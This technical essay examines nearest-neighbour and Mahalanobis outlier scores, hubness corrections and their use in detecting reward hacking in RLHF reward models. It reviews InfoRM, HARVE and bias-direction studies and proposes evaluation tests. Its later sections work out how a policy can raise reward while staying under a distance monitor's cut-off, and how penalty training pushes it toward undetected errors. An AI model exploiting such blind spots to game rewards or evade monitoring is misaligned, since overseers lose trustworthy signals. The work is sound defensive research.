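In high dimensions, a nearest-neighbour score can measure almost the same thing as distance from the mean. Take 10,000 reference states from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d = 4,096 dimensions, and a candidate at distance r from the mean in a random direction. Its squared distances to the reference states have a mean of d + r² and a standard deviation of √(2d + 4r²). The 10th nearest lies about 3.1 standard deviations below that mean:

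| Candidate | Distance from the mean | Typical distance to a reference state | Distance to the 10th nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 64.0 | 90.5 | 87.8 |
| Unfamiliar, 10% closer to the mean | 57.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Unfamiliar, 10% farther from the mean | 70.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

Nearly all the reference states lie between 62 and 66 units from the mean, and the second candidate is far outside that range. It still gets a lower score than a familiar candidate. Among familiar candidates, the squared score correlates at about 0.99 with the squared distance from the mean.

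The neighbours that produce these scores are disproportionately hubs. On average, a candidate's ten nearest reference states are almost two standard deviations closer to the mean than a typical reference state, so candidates with nothing in common share many of the same neighbours. This matters even more if an engineer also uses information about the neighbours, such as whether their rewards were right. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, point out that information from hubs spreads too widely and information from anti-hubs is essentially lost.

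Anti-hubs look like outliers for the same reason. In the example, nearly half of the 10,000 reference states are not among the ten nearest neighbours of any other state, although all come from the same distribution. Most of these states are slightly farther from the mean than average, so their own nearest-neighbour distances are slightly larger too. An engineer who cleans the reference set by deleting the states with the largest distances would remove anti-hubs first, and new responses from the same region would then look even less familiar.

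A point's k-occurrence can serve as an outlier score, with a low count suggesting an outlier. *Reverse Nearest Neighbors in Unsupervised Distance-Based Outlier Detection* (Radovanovic, Nanopoulos and Ivanovic, 2015) examines such counts. In the Gaussian example, the distance from the mean varies by only about 0.7 units, so a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in every coordinate is easy to notice, because it moves a typical state from 64 to 66 units. This doesn't support the prevailing view, described in the paper, that distance concentration hinders outlier detection by making all points look like almost equally good outliers. But the example also shows a weakness of the counts. If half of all ordinary points have a count of zero, a count of zero can't separate them from real outliers, and a larger k is needed to make the counts informative.

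### Does whitening make hubs worse?

In theory, whitening should make hubs larger, because hubs grow as data vary in more independent ways and whitening gives every direction the same variance. IsoScore uses the effective dimension, (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²), as its effective number of directions.

After whitening, every λⱼ is 1, so the effective dimension is d² / d = d. For hidden states with d = 4,096, whitening would raise an effective dimension of 20 to 4,096. In Radovanović and colleagues' samples of Gaussian data, an increase from 20 dimensions to only 100 raised k-skewness from about 2 to 19.

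Standardisation usually has a much smaller effect. It sets every coordinate's variance to 1, so the effective dimension becomes d² divided by the sum of all squared correlations, including each coordinate's correlation of 1 with itself. If the squared correlation between different coordinates averages 0.01 (a typical correlation of only ±0.1), the effective dimension of 4,096 coordinates is about 98.

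The closest experimental evidence on perfectly whitened data comes from Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*. They drew 10,000 points from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, which is what whitening would produce if hidden states were Gaussian. These are the k-skewness values for k = 10:

| Dimensions | Unnormalised | Length-normalised |
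|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.27 |
| 768 | 11.62 | 0.37 |

*A computational study on outliers in world music* measured hubs among 8,200 recordings using the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance after whitening. With 60 neighbours per recording, the skewness was 10.1. The top 129 recordings each appeared in more than 1,000 neighbour lists, so they filled over a quarter of all places in the lists. Another 3,332 recordings, or 41%, appeared in none.

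Neither experiment compares the same hidden states before and after whitening, so the claim that whitening worsens hubs in a reward model remains an inference. It could be wrong if hidden states lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, because whitening stretches such a surface without adding dimensions, and the number of hubs might change little. The inference is strongest if the low-variance directions contain mostly independent noise, because whitening enlarges that noise until it determines which points are neighbours. An engineer can check a particular model by measuring k-skewness before and after whitening.

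Length-normalising after whitening should remove most of the hubs that whitening creates, because it puts all states at the same distance from the mean. The states should be centred first, because the k-occurrences stayed skewed when Nielsen and Hansen normalised Gaussian data with a nonzero mean without centring it. But the length of a whitened state is its Mahalanobis distance, so normalising also removes the quantity that the previous section used to detect unfamiliar responses. An engineer who wants to use both length and direction needs two scores, the Mahalanobis distance and a cosine nearest-neighbour score on the whitened states.

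### Rescaling distances to weaken hubs

A different approach changes the distances between hidden states but not the states themselves. A hub is close to almost every other point, so being close to it should count for less. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) proposed mutual proximity for this purpose and adapted two older methods, local scaling and NICDM (the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure). Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) applies the same idea to cosines between two separate sets, such as the words of two languages.

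In these formulas, d is the original distance between x and y, σ is a point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and m is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours.

| Method | Value for the pair x and y |
|---|---|
| Local scaling | 1 − exp(−d² / (σₓ σ_y)) |
| NICDM | d / √(mₓ m_y) |
| Mutual proximity | 1 − the share of other points that are farther than d from x and also farther than d from y |
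| CSLS | 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y), where r is a point's average cosine with its k nearest neighbours in the other set |

CSLS is a similarity, so higher values mean closer, while the other three are distances.

For example, a candidate could be 87 units from a hub and 87.5 units from an ordinary reference state. If m is 86 for the hub and 88 for the ordinary state, NICDM divides the distances by √86 and √88, and divides both by the same factor for the candidate. Leaving out that shared factor, the results are 9.38 and 9.33, so the ordinary state becomes the nearer one.

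The same division can make a remote candidate look ordinary. Suppose a candidate is 10 units from each of its k nearest reference states, whose own average neighbour distance is 1. Its original distance is 10 times a familiar candidate's, but its NICDM distance is only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large, because its own remoteness is part of the divisor. If its neighbours are themselves isolated, with an average neighbour distance of 10, its NICDM distance is exactly 1, the same as a familiar candidate's. A few responses cut off at the length limit could form such a sparse region in a reference set, and any strange response that landed among them would get an ordinary score from both NICDM and LOF.

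Local scaling is useful when a region is sparse because it contains a rare kind of good response. If a reference set contains thousands of programs and only a few poems, a new poem is far from its neighbours just because there are so few poems. Local scaling corrects for that, but it applies the same correction to a sparse region of meaningless outliers.

Mutual proximity fails in another way, because it can give moderately and extremely remote candidates the same score. If a candidate is farther from a reference state than every other reference state is, no other point is farther from both of them than they are from each other, and the distance is exactly 1. Such candidates still look unfamiliar, but a penalty based on this score stops growing once the policy has moved far enough away.

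### Fewer hubs do not guarantee better neighbours

Feldbauer and Flexer made the broadest comparison of these methods. They tested 12 of them on 50 data sets, including text, images and gene activity, and measured how well a point's nearest neighbours predict its class. They did not test CSLS.

Local scaling, NICDM and mutual proximity all gave significantly better classification than plain Euclidean distance, but only local scaling was also significantly better than cosine distance. These methods raised the share of neighbour relations that hold in both directions from 50% to about 74%. They mainly helped data sets with a k-skewness above about 1.2 and did little harm to other data sets. On 10,000 points, exact mutual proximity took 23 minutes, a Gaussian approximation of it took 8 seconds, and local scaling took 4 seconds. Feldbauer and colleagues' software includes approximations whose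 computation grows only in proportion to the number of points.

Some methods removed hubs but made classification worse. For example, counting how many neighbours two points share reduced hubness about as much as local scaling did but lowered accuracy, probably because such counts can take only a few different values. Across all methods, classification accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success in making neighbour relations mutual, but −0.05 with success in removing the advantage of central points. An engineer who chooses a correction only because it reduces k-skewness may therefore choose one that lowers accuracy.

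The comparison only tests classification, where every test point belongs to a known class and a method isn't penalised for making a remote point look ordinary. A reliability score has to detect unfamiliar responses, so the same change is an error.

Nielsen and Hansen's results on sentence vectors raise similar doubts about k-skewness. They used Sentence-BERT, a family of models trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Besides mutual proximity, they tested a correction called f-norm, which replaces each coordinate's values, in rank order, with sorted draws from a standard Gaussian, then length-normalises each vector. It works like standardisation followed by length-normalisation, except that it also changes the shape of each coordinate's distribution.

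The table averages their results for four pretrained models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts on 20 topics. The error is the share of posts that a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns to the wrong topic. The Robin Hood score is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to be reassigned to give every point the same k-occurrence.

| Correction | Error | k-skewness | Robin Hood score |
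|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 9.3 | 0.37 |
| f-norm | 31.2% | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Mutual proximity | 28.9% | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| f-norm, then mutual proximity | 28.9% | 2.0 | 0.30 |

f-norm removed most of the k-skewness but hardly changed the error. Mutual proximity increased the k-skewness and lowered the error. Nielsen and Hansen recommend the combination, but for these four models almost all of the improvement in classification came from mutual proximity. The error followed the Robin Hood score much more closely than it followed k-skewness, which a handful of extreme hubs can dominate.

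Nielsen and Hansen traced the extreme hubs to posts that were empty or contained only spaces. The collection has 268 such posts, and in the model they examined, ten had a k-occurrence above 100 both before and after mutual proximity. Empty or identical responses could also become hubs in a reward model's reference set, and deleting duplicates is simpler than correcting for them.

None of the corrections changed the error much on two other collections, where the pretrained models had a k-skewness of only about 2. Nielsen and Hansen suggest, as a rule of thumb, correcting for hubs when k-skewness exceeds 3. Very small sets may rarely reach this level. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, found values between 1.1 and 2.0 for 150 terms in four embedding models, each with at least 1,024 dimensions.

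f-norm is a poor choice for a reliability score, however well it removes hubs. It keeps only the rank of each value, so a value 50 standard deviations from the mean becomes the largest of the Gaussian draws, which is about 3.9 for 10,000 points. A candidate that is extreme in one coordinate, like one with an unusually large activation, would then look almost ordinary.

### Nearest-neighbour detection with and without length-normalisation

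*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) directly tests nearest-neighbour scores as detectors on image classifiers. It takes the vectors before the classification layer, normalises their length, and uses the Euclidean distance to the k-th nearest training image as the score. The paper compares this score with Mahalanobis distance computed from one mean per class. There was reason to expect the nearest-neighbour score to do better, because a statistical test had shown that the vectors within a class were not Gaussian.

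These are the average false-positive rates, again with a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images:

| Familiar images and network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, standard training | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, contrastive training | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard training | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, contrastive training | 63.2% | 38.5% |
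| ImageNet, vision transformer | 63.2% | 38.0% |

The averages don't show how much results differed between the sets of unfamiliar images. With standard training on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance did better than the nearest-neighbour score on three of the five sets. On pictures of house numbers, for example, it accepted 9% and the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28%. Its average was worse because it did much worse on the other two sets, accepting 84% of the images in one set of scenes. The nearest-neighbour score was more consistent across the sets, which is an advantage when nobody knows what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

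Length-normalisation was essential in the contrastively trained ImageNet network, where Sun and colleagues report that it improved the false-positive rate by 61.05%. Whether that figure is relative or in percentage points, the rate without normalisation must have been about 99%, worse than the 95% a random score would give. This happened because familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. Long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, while short vectors are close to everything, like the candidate in the Gaussian example that lay 10% closer to the mean.

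Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together and may let vector lengths vary more than usual, so the effect could be smaller in other networks. Müller and Hein also saw their largest gain from normalising in a contrastively trained ResNet50. Part of the nearest-neighbour score's advantage over Mahalanobis distance may therefore come from normalising the vectors rather than from using neighbours.

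In a reward model built on Llama or Qwen, the final normalisation has already equalised the lengths, apart from the effect of the gains, so length-normalising is unlikely to help as much as it did for Sun and colleagues. It may still have some effect, since it removed more than half of the hubs in Llama-3-8B in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment. An engineer can check whether the states of the policy's responses are shorter than the reference states, in which case an unnormalised Euclidean score could rate reward hacking as familiar.

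Sun and colleagues also tested LOF on the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, where it accepted 40.1% of unfamiliar images, compared with 11.1% for the plain nearest-neighbour score. LOF may miss remote candidates because it scores them relative to their neighbours' own density, although poorly chosen settings could also explain the result. Clipping unusually large activations helped much more than any refinement of the distance. In the contrastively trained ImageNet network, it lowered the nearest-neighbour score's false-positive rate from 38.5% to 26.5%. The unfamiliar images tended to have very high values in some coordinates, and clipping prevents these from dominating the vector.

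The theory behind the method treats the nearest-neighbour distance as a density estimate. For length-normalised vectors in d dimensions, the estimate depends on the distance r to the k-th neighbour among n points:

density ∝ k / (n r^(d − 1))

In 4,096 dimensions, a 1% larger distance lowers this estimate by a factor of about 10¹⁷. The ranking of candidates can still be useful, but the density values mean very little. The proof that the ranking is optimal assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region. Optimising a policy violates this assumption because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

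The reference set can be small if k shrinks with it. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 with all the training images and k = 10 with a random 1% of them, about ten per class. The false-positive rate was 38.5% with the full set and 39.2% with the smaller one. Using validation, they chose a k of about 0.1% of the reference set for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 0.4% for CIFAR-100. For 5,000 reference responses, the same percentages give a k between 5 and 20, which is a reasonable range to try first.

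## Do corrected distances flag unreliable rewards?

In the most direct evidence, Miao and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance separates reward-hacked responses from ordinary ones, but they measured it in a compressed version of the hidden state. In an ordinary reward model, they found that outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. It is still unclear whether any correction makes distance better at identifying wrong rewards in the kind of reward model described so far.

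### A reward model with a compressed hidden state

Miao and colleagues call their reward model InfoRM. It compresses the hidden state into a latent vector with 128 or 256 coordinates before computing the reward. A linear layer outputs a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation vⱼ for each latent coordinate j, and the model then adds random noise:

latent value = mⱼ + vⱼεⱼ

Here εⱼ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A small neural network computes the reward from the latent vector.

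Training adds a second term to the usual preference loss. For each response, this term is β times

½ Σⱼ (mⱼ² + vⱼ² − 1 − ln vⱼ²)

This sum is the KL divergence between the response's latent Gaussian and an isotropic one with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. It is zero only if every mⱼ is 0 and every vⱼ is 1, in which case the latent vector is pure noise. Training therefore penalizes information about the response, so it should keep only what helps predict preferences. A β of 0.1 worked best.

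Unlike the preference loss, the KL term penalises a shared offset. An offset of length 2 in the latent means adds 2 to each response's KL divergence, which adds 0.4 to the loss per pair when β is 0.1. By comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a preference loss of only 0.69 per pair.

Miao and colleagues use the latent vectors in two ways. Both need the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of responses from the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning:

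- IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation) subtracts γ times a response's Mahalanobis distance from its reward during training. They recommend γ = 0.1.
- MOP (Mahalanobis outlier probability) is the share of the policy's responses that fail a chi-squared test at the 1% level. With 128 latent coordinates, a response fails if its squared distance exceeds 168.

They tested both on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the policies on prompts from the same collections. GPT-4 then labelled the policies' responses as hacked or normal. Across all four models and fifteen prompt datasets, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones, which stayed close to the responses from before reinforcement learning.

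### Did the penalty improve the policies?

GPT-4 also compared policies trained with IBL against policies trained with InfoRM alone or with InfoRM and a KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Model | Helpful prompts, no penalty | Harmless prompts, no penalty | Helpful prompts, KL penalty | Harmless prompts, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
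| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking late in training. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone had already stopped the visible hacking, so the penalty helped less. The KL penalty was nearly as good on harmlessness prompts but much worse on helpfulness prompts, probably because it also limited useful changes to the policy.

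Much of the total improvement came from the compression, not the distance. With Llama2-7B and no penalty, the policy trained with InfoRM beat the policy trained with the standard reward model on 58.5% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13.9%. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs unlike the training data, InfoRM also chose the better response more often than the standard reward model, by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points across the four models.

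MOP stayed low throughout training with IBL, but this is weak evidence that IBL prevents hacking. IBL penalises large Mahalanobis distances and MOP counts them, so MOP would fall even if the policy found a way to hack the reward while keeping the distance small. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because they don't use the distance.

Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against a different, standard reward model. The resulting policy did much better than one trained to the end, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. A simpler signal, such as a sudden rise in average response length, might have worked as well.

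### Which distance separated the hacked responses?

Miao and colleagues compared three distances in InfoRM's latent space, using Llama2-7B and the prompts in AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions:

- With Mahalanobis distance, the hacked responses formed a separate group.
- With Euclidean distance, they overlapped heavily with the other responses.
- With cosine distance, all the responses piled up near zero.

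Vectors in a cone with very unequal variances would produce this pattern, for the reasons given in earlier sections. The pattern is still surprising, because InfoRM's training pushes the latent vectors towards an isotropic Gaussian centred on zero. If the variances were equal and the coordinates uncorrelated, Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance would rank all responses identically. If the mean were close to zero, cosine distances from it would be spread widely. The latent vectors therefore seem to be far from the training target.

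One possible reason is that the target includes the noise. If the reward doesn't need a latent coordinate, the penalty is lowest when mⱼ = 0 and vⱼ = 1 for every response. The formula for IBL appears to use only the means, without the noise. The coordinate would then hardly vary, and Mahalanobis distance would greatly enlarge whatever variation remained.

The other comparison was between InfoRM and a standard reward model. In plots of the standard model's hidden states, outliers were more scattered and often were not hacked responses. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to InfoRM's compression, which removes details irrelevant to preferences, and conclude that IBL and MOP work only with InfoRM.

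The isotropic training target may also help explain the difference, because it penalises the offset that standard training does not, though it may not remove the offset entirely. This is an inference, since InfoRM differs from a standard reward model in several ways. For example, its latent vector has far fewer coordinates, so a large deviation in one direction is less likely to be masked by thousands of others.

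The plots are not enough to rule out Mahalanobis distance in standard reward models. They show hidden states in two dimensions, apparently using t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances. t-SNE also usually starts from Euclidean distances, which a few rogue dimensions can dominate. A fairer comparison would reduce the standard model's hidden states to their top 128 principal components, compute Mahalanobis distances there, and test how well they separate the same hacked responses. If they did as well as InfoRM's distances, the smaller number of dimensions would probably explain InfoRM's performance.

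### What GPT-4 counted as hacking

The labels do not show whether a reward was wrong. GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the response, and had to label the response as hacked if it did any of three things:

- repeated the same content severely,
- refused a harmless request out of excessive caution,
- strayed far from the question.

A repetitive response was labeled as hacked even if the reward model correctly gave it a low reward, while a fluent answer with a false claim and a high reward was labeled as normal. The labels therefore cover the kinds of hacking that are easiest to see, and a distance that detects those kinds might still miss a well-written mistake.

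Length could explain part of the separation. In one of the paper's examples of hacking, the response answers a question about soil for cacti, then adds advice on moving the plant indoors and back outdoors. Policies trained with the standard reward model wrote much longer responses than those trained with InfoRM, and IBL shortened responses further. A rule that flags the longest responses might identify many of the same cases, but it would be less likely to catch a short, unnecessary refusal.

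Before computing MOP, Miao and colleagues also transform the latent vectors with a mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. Invertible linear maps don't change Mahalanobis distance, so a mapping that helps must be nonlinear or drop dimensions. Part of MOP's success may therefore come from the mapping rather than the distance.

They then keep only the samples within a certain Mahalanobis distance, so that the remaining samples look more Gaussian. If this removes unusual responses from the reference set, MOP no longer has a natural baseline of 1%. Suppose the filter discards 10% of the reference responses and the test uses the same cut-off. About 10% of new responses from the model would then fail the test even before any reinforcement learning. Comparing MOP with the failure rate on held-out reference responses would fix this.

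The evidence for separation also consists of histograms and scatter plots, which show that the groups differ but not how many hacked responses a given cut-off would catch or how many normal ones it would wrongly flag. An AUROC for each distance would make the comparison much more informative.

### How much reward can a policy gain at a fixed distance?

Miao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use Mahalanobis distance, and their argument has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' bound in the first section. Subtracting the largest possible error from the reward gives the lowest reward consistent with the data. This cautious approach is called pessimism.

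The argument fits InfoRM only loosely. The proof assumes a linear reward head, but InfoRM computes its reward with a small neural network. The proof also assumes that the latent vectors have mean zero, which the cosine results make doubtful. Finally, it treats preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from one distribution, but if that were exactly true, no reward model could tell them apart better than chance.

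The bound also covers only errors caused by limited data. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference more precisely from more data. Its weights will then match the annotators' choices, but a policy can still exploit the preference for length.

A similar calculation shows how much reward such a policy could gain. Take a linear head with weights w and a reference set with covariance S. A response that deviates from the reference mean by δ changes the reward by w · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

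w · δ ≤ √(wᵀSw) × √(δᵀS⁻¹δ)

The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. At distance c, the largest possible gain is therefore

c √(wᵀSw)

and the policy reaches it by moving in the direction Sw. The square root is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference set, so a response at distance c can have a reward at most c standard deviations above the mean.

In the three-candidate example, the standard deviations were 5, 1 and 0.1. Let the head's weights be (1, 1, 1). The reward then has a standard deviation of √26.01 = 5.1. The 1% cut-off for Mahalanobis distance in three dimensions is 3.37, so a policy can gain 3.37 × 5.1 = 17.2 before the test flags its response. This is how it does so:

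| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

The first coordinate provides 96% of the gain. Euclidean distance would detect this change easily, because the response is 16.5 units from the mean and only 1% of Gaussian reference responses would be more than about 12.9 units away. So the correction that stops a rogue dimension from dominating the distance also makes large changes along it look ordinary.

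Whether this is a problem depends on what the first coordinate represents. The reference set covers that coordinate well, and if the preference data do too, they should determine its weight accurately. The response deserves its higher reward if the coordinate tracks correctness, but the reward may be far too high if the coordinate tracks length.

The blind spot grows with the number of dimensions, because a single deviation has to be larger to reach the cut-off. In 4,096 dimensions, the reward of an otherwise average response can be 14.6 standard deviations above the mean before the test flags it. Best-of-n sampling with 512 Gaussian rewards typically selects one about 3 standard deviations above the mean. That adds only about 9 to the squared distance, less than its ordinary variation even in 128 dimensions. A distance score would almost never flag such a selection, but comparing the reward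 with the usual rewards would show that it is unusually high.

The penalty has a related weakness. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and the weight wⱼ is positive, moving one standard deviation σⱼ along coordinate j raises the reward by wⱼσⱼ. The move raises the Mahalanobis distance by at most 1, so the penalty grows by at most γ. The penalty can therefore stop a policy only in coordinates where wⱼσⱼ is smaller than γ. With γ = 0.5, it could stop a move along the third coordinate in the example, where wⱼσⱼ is 0.1, but never one along the first, where it is 5.

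The penalty protects against changes that are rare among familiar responses and hardly affect their rewards. A small γ was enough in Miao and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that hacking there changed the latent vectors mainly in this way. Hacked responses also had large Mahalanobis distances but ordinary Euclidean ones, which supports this reading. The calculation is only a rough guide because InfoRM's reward isn't linear.

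### What do the important directions encode?

The danger of the blind spot depends on whether the highest-variance directions encode something a policy can exploit. Two 2026 studies identify directions in reward models' hidden states that are related to known biases.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, using the last layer's hidden state at the last token. To find a length direction, they had a language model lengthen correct answers to grade-school math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The direction is the average hidden state of the long answers minus that of the short ones. They then removed each hidden state's component along this direction before passing the state to the reward head.

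Removing the direction from an older reward model based on DeBERTa reduced the rank correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the direction reduced this bias too. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

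A single direction can carry much of the effect of length on the reward. A mixed reference set contains both short and long responses, so the variance along this direction could be large. If it is, a moderate increase in length will add little to the Mahalanobis distance, while Euclidean distance may mostly measure length. An engineer can check by comparing pᵀSp, where p is the unit vector along the length direction, with the average variance per direction.

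Other biases may not affect distance. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this bias without side effects, such as making the models agree less often with users who were right. Responses that agree with the user are probably common in any reference set, so a response that agrees with a false claim may not be far from that set.

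In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) looked for directions related to hacking itself. They collected 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model, for example by citing a fake authority or leaving out necessary caveats. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance, and the two answers in these pairs are nearly the same length. Eight reward models with linear heads preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of test pairs.

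For each of a model's three or four weakest categories, Liu and colleagues took the training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the difference between the flawed and the good hidden state. These differences span a small hacking subspace. They then changed the reward head by subtracting a multiple of its component in that subspace:

new w = w − αPw

Here P projects a vector onto the subspace, and α is between 1.1 and 2.5, depending on the model. In the targeted categories, the rate of preferring the good answer rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. The paper says that the other categories also improved in all eight models, but its results show small declines in three.

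The edit doesn't change any hidden states, so a distance score would be exactly the same before and after, even though the rewards had become much more reliable for some kinds of response.

The hacking directions overlap with length. Liu and colleagues took the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of good answers and called it a style direction. Its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. They argue that the direction represents a broader style and not just length, because a pair's difference along it correlated at only 0.20 with the pair's difference in length. But most of their pairs have nearly equal lengths by design, so even a pure length direction could produce a low correlation.

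Part of the overlap could also come from rogue dimensions, which are coordinates that vary much more than the rest. One such coordinate can dominate both directions and make them look similar even when their other coordinates differ. Standardising the hidden states before computing the cosine would test this.

Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy in the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, with changes ranging from −15.4 to +8.6. Removing the rest of the hacking directions raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while removing those directions in full raised it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues infer that several directions interact. Accuracy changes only when the order of a pair flips, so a simpler possibility is that each partial correction flips few pairs while the full correction flips many.

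The hacking directions also had an average cosine of 0.24 with the reward head when the researchers used only the pairs that fooled the model, compared with −0.05 for all pairs. Using only those pairs guaranteed a positive value, because the difference between the hidden states in each pair points partly along w, so the average difference must too.

Both studies found directions that affect the reward, but those directions don't necessarily have the most variance. A direction can affect the reward strongly because its weight is large, even if the hidden states hardly vary along it. In their main results, neither these studies nor Miao and colleagues report mean cosine, IsoScore or k-skewness for a standard reward model's hidden states. The extent of the cone and the number of hubs in reward models therefore remain uncertain, and the evidence from language models in earlier sections is only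 a guide.

### A comparison with correct answers

Yu and colleagues come closer to testing whether a score detects wrong rewards, because their tasks have answers that a program can check. Their score is a small network's squared error in predicting the reward model's hidden state. They trained that network on typical responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which also wrote the candidates.

They also tried ignoring the reward and choosing the response with the lowest score, which means the most predictable one. These are the accuracies when choosing among 512 responses:

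| Task | Reward only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Choosing responses by familiarity worked better than choosing them by reward on all three tasks. On MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and on BigBench-Hard, using the reward at all made the choice worse. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the score also worked on tasks outside its training data.

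Predicting the reward model's hidden states was important to this success. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead, the best accuracy on GSM8K with 512 responses fell from 81.0% to 74.9%.

Part of the effect may come from responses that lacked a usable answer. Accuracy was only 1.7% when reward alone chose the responses, so many of them probably had this problem. A check for length and format might have rejected them too.

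The score sums squared errors over the raw coordinates. Predicting the hidden state removes at least the shared offset, but a rogue dimension that is hard to predict could still account for most of the error. Dividing each coordinate's error by its standard deviation on held-out typical responses is a correction that would be easy to test on a task with known answers.

### How to test whether a correction helps

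A useful test needs a way to label wrong rewards without using the distance. Correct answers are best where they exist. Otherwise, an engineer can use human judgements or a much stronger reward model, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward. But a stronger model trained on similar data may have some of the same biases as the weaker one, and the test would then miss their shared errors.

The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so it makes more sense to compare responses to the same prompt. The engineer can collect pairs in which the reward model prefers the worse response and count how often that response gets the higher reliability score. Guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues' pairs would suit this test well because the two responses in each pair have similar lengths, so a score can't succeed on length alone. The test also needs pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, since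 a score that is always higher for the flawed response detects flaws in responses rather than errors in the reward.

AUROC works for single responses if the engineer has labelled each one as overrated or not. With 100 responses of each kind, an AUROC of 70% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so a small improvement could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Testing every score on the same responses makes the comparison more precise.

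The competing scores should include length alone and the reward itself, since very high rewards are more likely to be too high. To measure how much the distance adds to them, an engineer can fit a simple classifier to length and reward, then add the distance and compare AUROC on new prompts. If AUROC rises only from 85% to 86%, the distance has little practical value, even if its AUROC by itself is 80%.

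To find out why a correction helps, the engineer can delete the few coordinates with the largest σᵢ⁴ and recompute every score. If Euclidean distance then does as well as Mahalanobis distance, rogue dimensions were probably the main problem, and a full covariance matrix is unnecessary. If Euclidean distance gets worse, the deleted coordinates contained useful information, perhaps about length or truncation. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen coordinates shows how much change to expect by chance.

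For nearest-neighbour scores, with the policy's responses as candidates, comparing k-skewness before and after the correction shows whether hubs became less extreme. Feldbauer and Flexer's results suggest that lower k-skewness can help explain better error detection but does not by itself show that detection improved.

All of these measurements need repeating as the policy changes, because a score that detects errors early in training may fail later, when the policy exploits a different weakness in the reward model. The engineer should fix the reference set and the cut-off before training, using held-out responses to choose the cut-off. The score should then be tested at several points during training and with several values of n in best-of-n sampling.

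This matters most when the score is part of the training objective. A policy trained against r − γs learns to raise the reward without raising the distance, so the remaining errors are ones the distance does not detect. A test on responses from an ordinary policy would overstate how well the score works. The engineer should therefore also train a policy with each corrected distance as the penalty, tune γ separately for each, and compare the true quality of their responses.
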